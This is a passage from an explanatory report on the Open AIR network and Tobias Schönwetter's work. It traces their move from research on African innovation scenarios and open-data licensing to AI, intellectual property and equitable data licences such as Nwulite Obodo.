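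The editors agreed that better patent examination could be useful, but preferred to spend resources on tools closer to the needs of marginalised innovators. Pouris's argument is stronger, because a patent can block people who would never apply for one themselves. In Mozambique, Fernando dos Santos and Simão Pelembe found 18 patents on biofuel technology, all filed by foreign companies. They expected small producers to struggle with licence fees for the newer methods.

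Finally, he objected to the recommendation to look forward, because history also has lessons. He cited the economist Ha-Joon Chang, who suggests that today's rich countries refused to set up patent systems while they were developing. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the editors also tell governments to learn from the experience of others, and Chang's history supports their warning against adopting foreign rules too early. *Open Innovation in Africa* later repeated the recommendation almost unchanged.

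### Three futures for 2035

While the case studies were under way, another part of the network developed scenarios of what African innovation might look like in 2035. Shirin Elahi, a consultant who had worked on scenarios for the United Nations AIDS programme and the European Patent Office, led this work from 2010 to 2013. Scenarios are plausible futures that people can use to test their plans, rather than predictions.

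As de Beer, Elahi and Ndelle explain in *Foresight Research on African Innovation* (2025), the team adapted a method that the oil company Shell had made popular. Participants list the forces that could change the future and rank them by importance and uncertainty. They then choose two of these forces and draw a grid with four cells, using each cell as the start of a story about the future. A grid based on state power and openness to trade, for example, would have one cell for a strong state with closed borders and another for a weak state with open ones.

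The team held ten workshops. At one in Nairobi in 2012, participants drew between 20 and 30 grids and distilled them into five possible scenarios. They asked whether each was plausible, relevant to IP and development, and challenging to the assumptions of likely readers. Three remained at the end. The table is based on the account of them in *Open Innovation in Africa*.

| Future | How innovation works | Who does well | Who loses out |
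|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless Engagement | High-tech businesses join a global service economy with common technical and legal standards | Skilled, well-connected entrepreneurs and international investors | People without the education or affordable technology to take part |
| Informal the New Normal | People combine and adapt ideas within networks of personal trust | Adaptable people with many contacts | People without such contacts, or who lose jobs in a shrinking formal sector |
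| Sincerely Africa | Communities reinterpret traditional knowledge and manage their own natural resources | Trusted and respected members of a community | Outsiders with no roots in a community |

The network published the results as *Knowledge & Innovation in Africa* in 2013. Elahi and de Beer argued that IP rights would matter in all three futures, but that the most important rights would differ in each. Patents and copyright mostly protect knowledge that people can write down and use anywhere. Much of a mechanic's knowledge is harder to put into words, and its value may depend more on apprenticeship, loyal customers or being first to offer a repair. A government that expected the informal future would therefore have less reason to spend money on patents.

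Open AIR treated the three futures as equally plausible. Events can't easily prove them wrong, because a country may resemble one future in its capital and another in its villages. The best way to judge the scenarios is by whether they improved anyone's decisions.

In late September 2024, about halfway to 2035, Open AIR held a three-day workshop in Wakefield, Québec, to review the scenarios. The 20 participants included people who had built them, others in or close to the network, and funders. They reported that researchers had used the scenarios to find neglected topics, and that academics, policymakers and international organisations had used them too. But de Beer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had systematically tracked this use, and they found no published method for doing so. The participants agreed that the network should track it in future.

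The participants also decided that the scenarios were still useful. They plan to use them in the new climate partnership for "wind-tunnelling", or asking how a proposed policy would perform in each future. For example, a rule that helps green technology firms in the Wireless Engagement scenario might do nothing for informal workshops, and researchers could then change it before a government adopted it.

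De Beer and Elahi reached this favourable verdict on their own scenarios, and IDRC had helped to pay for both the original exercise and the review. The workshop aimed partly to update the forces driving change, but the paper does not report which had grown stronger or weaker since 2013, or which future now looks closest. Schönwetter co-led the project that produced the scenarios and helped to summarise them in *Open Innovation in Africa*, but he is not an author of the 2025 reassessment.

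### From sharing to growing a business

In *Open Innovation in Africa*, De Beer and colleagues also argue that sharing knowledge can build platforms for new businesses and lead to good jobs and economic growth. The 2014 case studies offer little direct evidence of this. Nagla Rizk, for example, found that Egypt's independent musicians did not mind people copying their recordings and expected payment only for live performances. She proposed that they combine free music online with paid concerts and optional contributions, but she had not tested this model. The network later studied how openness affects whether African innovations can scale up.

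Makerspaces face the same problem, since they share tools and designs but still have to cover their costs. mAkE, a European Union project that Open AIR joined through its Cape Town hub, produced an open catalogue of business models to help makerspaces sustain themselves, according to Open AIR's website. The catalogue is the work of that wider partnership rather than Schönwetter's own finding.

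## How did the network and Schönwetter turn to data and AI?

Schönwetter came to data through copyright licensing. By 2015, some African governments were putting statistics and maps online, but it was often unclear whether people could legally reuse them. Willmers, van Schalkwyk and Schonwetter (2015) studied this problem in two of the continent's busiest open data projects, a national portal in Kenya and a municipal one in Cape Town.

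According to the Web Foundation (2015), the IP Unit hosted the project and IDRC funded it. The credits do not mention Open AIR, so this first step belongs to Schönwetter and his unit more than to the network.

### Open data in Kenya and Cape Town

The researchers distinguished data that people can download for free from data they may also adapt and republish. They read each portal's policies and terms, then interviewed people who worked on the two projects.

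Kenya launched its portal in July 2011, and by June 2015 it held over 500 datasets. Its terms allowed any reuse, including for profit, but the labels on individual datasets were confusing. Some carried CC0, a Creative Commons tool that owners use to give up all their rights. Others had the words "Public Domain", which staff had picked because the option was near the top of a drop-down menu and easier to understand. A few had no licence. The national statistics bureau gave some data to the portal for unrestricted use but reserved all rights on its own website.

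Cape Town's portal opened in January 2015 and had 33 datasets five months later. Officials told the researchers that people could use the data for anything, including business. But the city's four-page terms prohibited anyone from copying its intellectual property without written permission. A cautious app developer would have had to ask the city first, which an open licence would have made unnecessary.

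The city had consulted Creative Commons South Africa but found its licences too generic, partly because officials wanted more explicit wording on misuse. The article discloses in a footnote that Schönwetter took part in those discussions as the organisation's legal lead. He was therefore helping to assess a city that had rejected licences he represented. However, the contradiction between what officials said and what the terms allowed is plain from the documents and does not depend on his judgement.

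Willmers and colleagues concluded that licences are a useful sign of whether an organisation has really accepted that others will reuse its data. They recommended more training for officials and more attention to their worries about risk. The study focused on getting governments to release data and did not examine who would profit most from it.

### AI becomes a research topic

Members of the network were writing about AI by the early 2020s. In 2023, Schönwetter, Ncube, Desmond Oriakhogba and Isaac Rutenberg edited the book *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Africa*. It includes a chapter by Chijioke Okorie on IP strategies for AI and one by Angeline Wairegi and Melissa Omino on using AI to preserve Indigenous knowledge in Kenya.

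Open AIR now lists AI among five topics that run across its research, alongside laws and policies, gender and equality, maker movements, and ways of measuring innovation. Its three main themes are still technology hubs, Indigenous knowledge, and informal innovation.

The scoping study that led to the Regulation for Innovation project brought data into the network's larger plans. De Beer and colleagues published it in late 2022 as a proposed research agenda for lower-income countries. Rizk and Schönwetter then developed the study's work on data into Open AIR's Working Paper 29, published in August 2024.

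### Six challenges and five conclusions

Rizk and Schönwetter reviewed academic and official literature and mapped the relevant regulators, laws and gaps. They selected six challenges for low- and middle-income countries and ranked three as urgent.

| Challenge | Main problem | Urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Digital divides | Many people lack the connections or skills to use digital services and contribute to them | |
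| Data divide and competition | Large companies hold most of the data, so local start-ups struggle to compete | Yes |
| AI, bias and inaccuracy | Data often leave out informal workers, women and migrants, and algorithms can make the errors worse | |
| Cross-border data flows | Tight restrictions may deter investment, but free flows may strengthen dominant foreign companies | |
| Platform work | Companies that assign jobs through apps control workers' data and often offer poor conditions | Yes |
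| IP and data ownership | Existing laws give poor answers about who may use data and who owns what AI produces | Yes |

Rizk and Schönwetter chose the three urgent challenges because each tends to involve a power imbalance that concentrates markets and widens gaps in development. A company with many users can collect more data, improve its service and attract still more users, which makes it hard for a newcomer to catch up. Regulation can make this worse. In 2019, Egypt introduced rules for ride-hailing apps that required payments small firms could not afford, and local businesses thought the government had designed the rules for companies like Uber.

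This reasoning doesn't fully explain the ranking. The authors write that cross-border data flows can increase market concentration, but leave those flows off the urgent list. They also don't measure how much harm each challenge causes. The choices may partly reflect their expertise, since Rizk's centre in Cairo studies platform work and Schönwetter specialises in IP.

The paper ends with five conclusions about regulation:

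- **Breadth:** regulators should draw on several disciplines, because data affects almost all of the Sustainable Development Goals.
- **Compatibility:** national, regional and global rules should work together.
- **Participation:** governments should combine rules from above with ideas from citizens and small firms. Open data and freedom of information should be priorities.
- **New methods:** lawmakers should consider carefully when old rules can cover a new technology and when they need to invent different ones.
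- **Cooperation:** governments should work with each other and with outside groups, while each country builds capable regulators of its own.

Few people would object to any of these, and they offer more guidance on how to make rules than on what the rules should be. They can also conflict, since a country that adopts the same data rules as its neighbours has less freedom to tailor them to local needs. The paper does not explain which aim should come first.

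Working Paper 29 is a literature review, and much of it summarises reports by the World Bank, the United Nations and others. Rizk and Schönwetter do not say who wrote which part, so even the pages on IP, which are closest to Schönwetter's field, cannot be treated as his views alone.

### How the IP argument works

The paper takes three legal questions from a United Kingdom Intellectual Property Office consultation, which received 92 responses. The questions concern text and data mining, computer-generated works and patents on inventions that AI devises. They could arise together if, for example, a start-up in Durban trained a language model on the archives of local newspapers to sell a writing assistant in isiZulu.

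The start-up has to copy thousands of articles for training, and copyright protects most of them. South Africa's Copyright Act of 1978 has no specific exception for text and data mining. Its fair dealing provision covers research, but ACA2K's researchers found that provision too vague to rely on, and a company with a commercial product would be taking a risk. Asking every publisher for permission would take time and money. Rizk and Schönwetter warn that missing or narrow exceptions may hold back AI development, but they also want to protect the people who create and collect data, which here would include journalists. They do not propose a way to divide the benefits between the newspapers and the start-up.

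Once the assistant is on sale, a customer uses it to write an article. South African copyright law already protects computer-generated works and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. The author might be the start-up that built the system or the customer who asked for the article. Rizk and Schonwetter question whether an AI system can be "original" in the sense copyright requires, and whether such protection would devalue human creativity. The newspapers could also find themselves competing with articles from a model trained on their work.

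Finally, suppose the start-up's system devises a better method for reading damaged newsprint. South Africa is unusual in having granted a patent, in 2021, that named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler had filed similar applications elsewhere, and the UK Supreme Court rejected his case in 2023. South Africa's patent office checks only the formalities, so it did not assess whether the invention was new or inventive. The grant is therefore weak evidence that South African law accepts AI inventors, and it is an example of the unexamined patents that Pouris criticised.

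Rizk and Schönwetter worry that such patents could multiply into "thickets" of overlapping rights that a newcomer must get through before selling anything. The start-up might welcome one patent of its own, but a large company with better AI could file hundreds.

### South African law since 2024

The paper called for urgent research to inform South Africa's reform of IP law. That reform has been slow, and Open AIR's report for 2024–25 described the amendment process as "protracted". Parliament's Copyright Amendment Bill contains a fair use clause similar to the one Schönwetter and his ACA2K colleagues had recommended. The clause might give the start-up a stronger defence for its copying, but in October 2024 President Cyril Ramaphosa referred the bill to the Constitutional Court because of doubts about whether it was constitutional.

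South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the country's draft national AI policy in April 2026 after internal checks confirmed that its reference list included fictitious sources, as reported in ITWeb's *UCT research warns SA cannot delay AI regulation* (2026). The country was still working on a policy that September.

The same article describes a new doctoral thesis in commercial law by Nokuthula Olorunju, from Schönwetter's university. Olorunju argues that existing laws, voluntary principles and self-regulation are not enough, and proposes binding rules based on the constitution, with an expert body to oversee AI. In 2024, Rizk and Schönwetter complained that some governments were responding to IP problems in a "somewhat haphazard way" because they lacked local research. Some of the research cited in the withdrawn draft did not exist, which is a more basic problem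 than a lack of local research.

### Should African data be open to everyone?

Okorie and Omino, two of Schönwetter's colleagues in the network, doubt that standard open licences are fair. In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (2025), they object that these licences give a global technology company and a small African research group the same terms, although the company has far more computing power, money and staff.

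They illustrate this with a story based on their conversations with African data scientists, linguists and others between 2019 and 2024. In the story, researchers and volunteers spend months annotating text in 20 African languages, and their funder releases the result under CC0. A global company quickly uses it to build a translation tool, then charges more than local schools and start-ups can pay. This shows how open data can harm the people who made it, but it isn't a documented case and cannot show how often this happens.

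Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, adds that a large company may fill the local market before African developers have the resources to use the same data.

Okorie and Omino support their argument with a 2022 judgment of South Africa's Constitutional Court, in a case brought by the organisation Blind SA. The court held that the law could not require permission from copyright owners as if blind and sighted readers were in the same position, which suggests that fair treatment can mean giving one group better terms. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because the court applied a constitutional ban on disability discrimination to a statute, whereas a data licence is a private arrangement.

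**How the licence works.** In 2024, Okorie and Omino developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence with other researchers. It puts two sets of terms in a single document:

- **Users in or from Africa and other developing countries** may use the data, but must share any adapted version under the same licence.
- **Users elsewhere** have the same obligation and must also give something back to the community that supplied the data. This could be money, access to computers or an equal role in the resulting project.

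According to Okorie and Omino, the licence also bars the first group from using the data commercially in Africa and developing countries. If the Durban start-up trained its model on a dataset under this licence, it could not sell the assistant in South Africa. The rule stops communities from paying for products made with their own data, but it could also hurt the local businesses that the licence is supposed to help.

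Geography is also a rough measure of need. A wealthy bank in Johannesburg would get easier terms than a volunteer language project in Lisbon. Okorie and Omino accept that geography and economic development are only one basis for different terms, and suggest that licences could vary by sector instead.

The licence would not meet the definition of openness that Schönwetter and his co-authors cited in 2015, which requires licences to treat users alike and allow use for any purpose. Okorie and Omino reply that a licence can still be open if it sets stricter terms for some users, provided it permits some access and use.

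Working Paper 29 takes elements of both positions. Rizk and Schönwetter call for open data, but also want regulation to address data sovereignty, meaning the control that a country or community has over its own data. They do not say what should happen when the two conflict. Part of the answer may be to apply different rules to different data, because a standard open licence suits a government budget better than it suits recordings of village elders. Rizk and Schönwetter were largely concerned with information that governments and large companies do not release, such as official statistics, while Okorie and Omino were thinking of languages and farming knowledge that communities have preserved for generations.

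The licence has had little practical testing. Tarkowski described it in April 2026 as "a single license applied to a single dataset", though he thought it valuable as an experiment. Mozilla commissioned his report and had also helped fund the licence. According to CIPIT's *NOODL*, Maseno University in Kenya adopted the licence in 2025 for Dholuo-language data.

Two obstacles could keep its use low. Creative Commons has acknowledged that many funders insist on CC0 or on CC BY, which requires only credit. Enforcement is also difficult. Okorie and Omino concede that dataset owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms, let alone sue them, and propose that governments set and enforce a standard for AI developers.

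### The Catalysing AI project

Okorie and Teshager Dagne of York University lead the network's main AI project, Catalysing AI's Potential in Africa through IP Innovation, with CAD 744,300 from IDRC. Open AIR lists three themes for the research:

- **Law:** how African countries and regional bodies deal with authorship, inventorship, ownership and the use of data to train AI.
- **Communities:** how AI affects traditional knowledge, and how communities could share data while keeping control of it.
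- **Business:** whether IP rules help or hinder AI companies in areas such as health, farming and education.

These themes address the questions in Working Paper 29 and the concerns behind the Nwulite Obodo licence. The researchers will analyse laws, carry out case studies, and design AI governance models with officials, IP offices, companies and civil society. They also plan to turn their findings into practical tools. Education News Canada's *York joins global research effort on innovation in Africa* (2025) mentions guides, handbooks and "policy hackathons" for early-career researchers, and puts York's share of the grant at CAD 167,000.

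The two projects that Open AIR won in 2025, one on AI and one on climate, started work in late 2025 and early 2026. The network's 2024–25 report therefore describes the AI project's plans but has no findings from it.

Open AIR's funding suggests that the network has added AI to its work without letting it take over. The AI grant makes up about 9 per cent of the core grant funding the network lists. Two of the core grants, for AI and climate, run past 2026, and the AI grant is about 23 per cent of their combined value.

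Grant figures also leave out some of the hubs' work. The Cairo hub runs an observatory on responsible AI for the Middle East and North Africa. In June 2025, the Nairobi hub hosted a conference on the state of AI in Africa and launched an East African AI policy hub there.

### Schönwetter's own work on AI

Open AIR's report names seven researchers on the AI project, including Schönwetter's Cape Town colleague Ncube but not Schönwetter himself. The 2023 book and Working Paper 29 therefore show his part in the network's turn to AI more clearly than the network's largest AI grant does.

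He has still taken part in public discussions of the subject. In February 2025, he gave opening remarks at a South African conference on copyright and the public interest, where AI governance was one of the topics. Later that year, he joined a workshop called "Enabling AI for Health Innovation and Access" at the AI for Good Summit in Geneva, an event linked to the World Health Organization and two other UN agencies. Open AIR lists only the titles of these sessions, not his arguments, so the paper with Rizk is better evidence of his views.

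Schönwetter also kept working on older questions. In 2024, he and Bram Van Wiele wrote about borrowing and creativity in South African music. Like training AI, musical borrowing raises the basic copyright problem of how much a creator may take from earlier work without permission.
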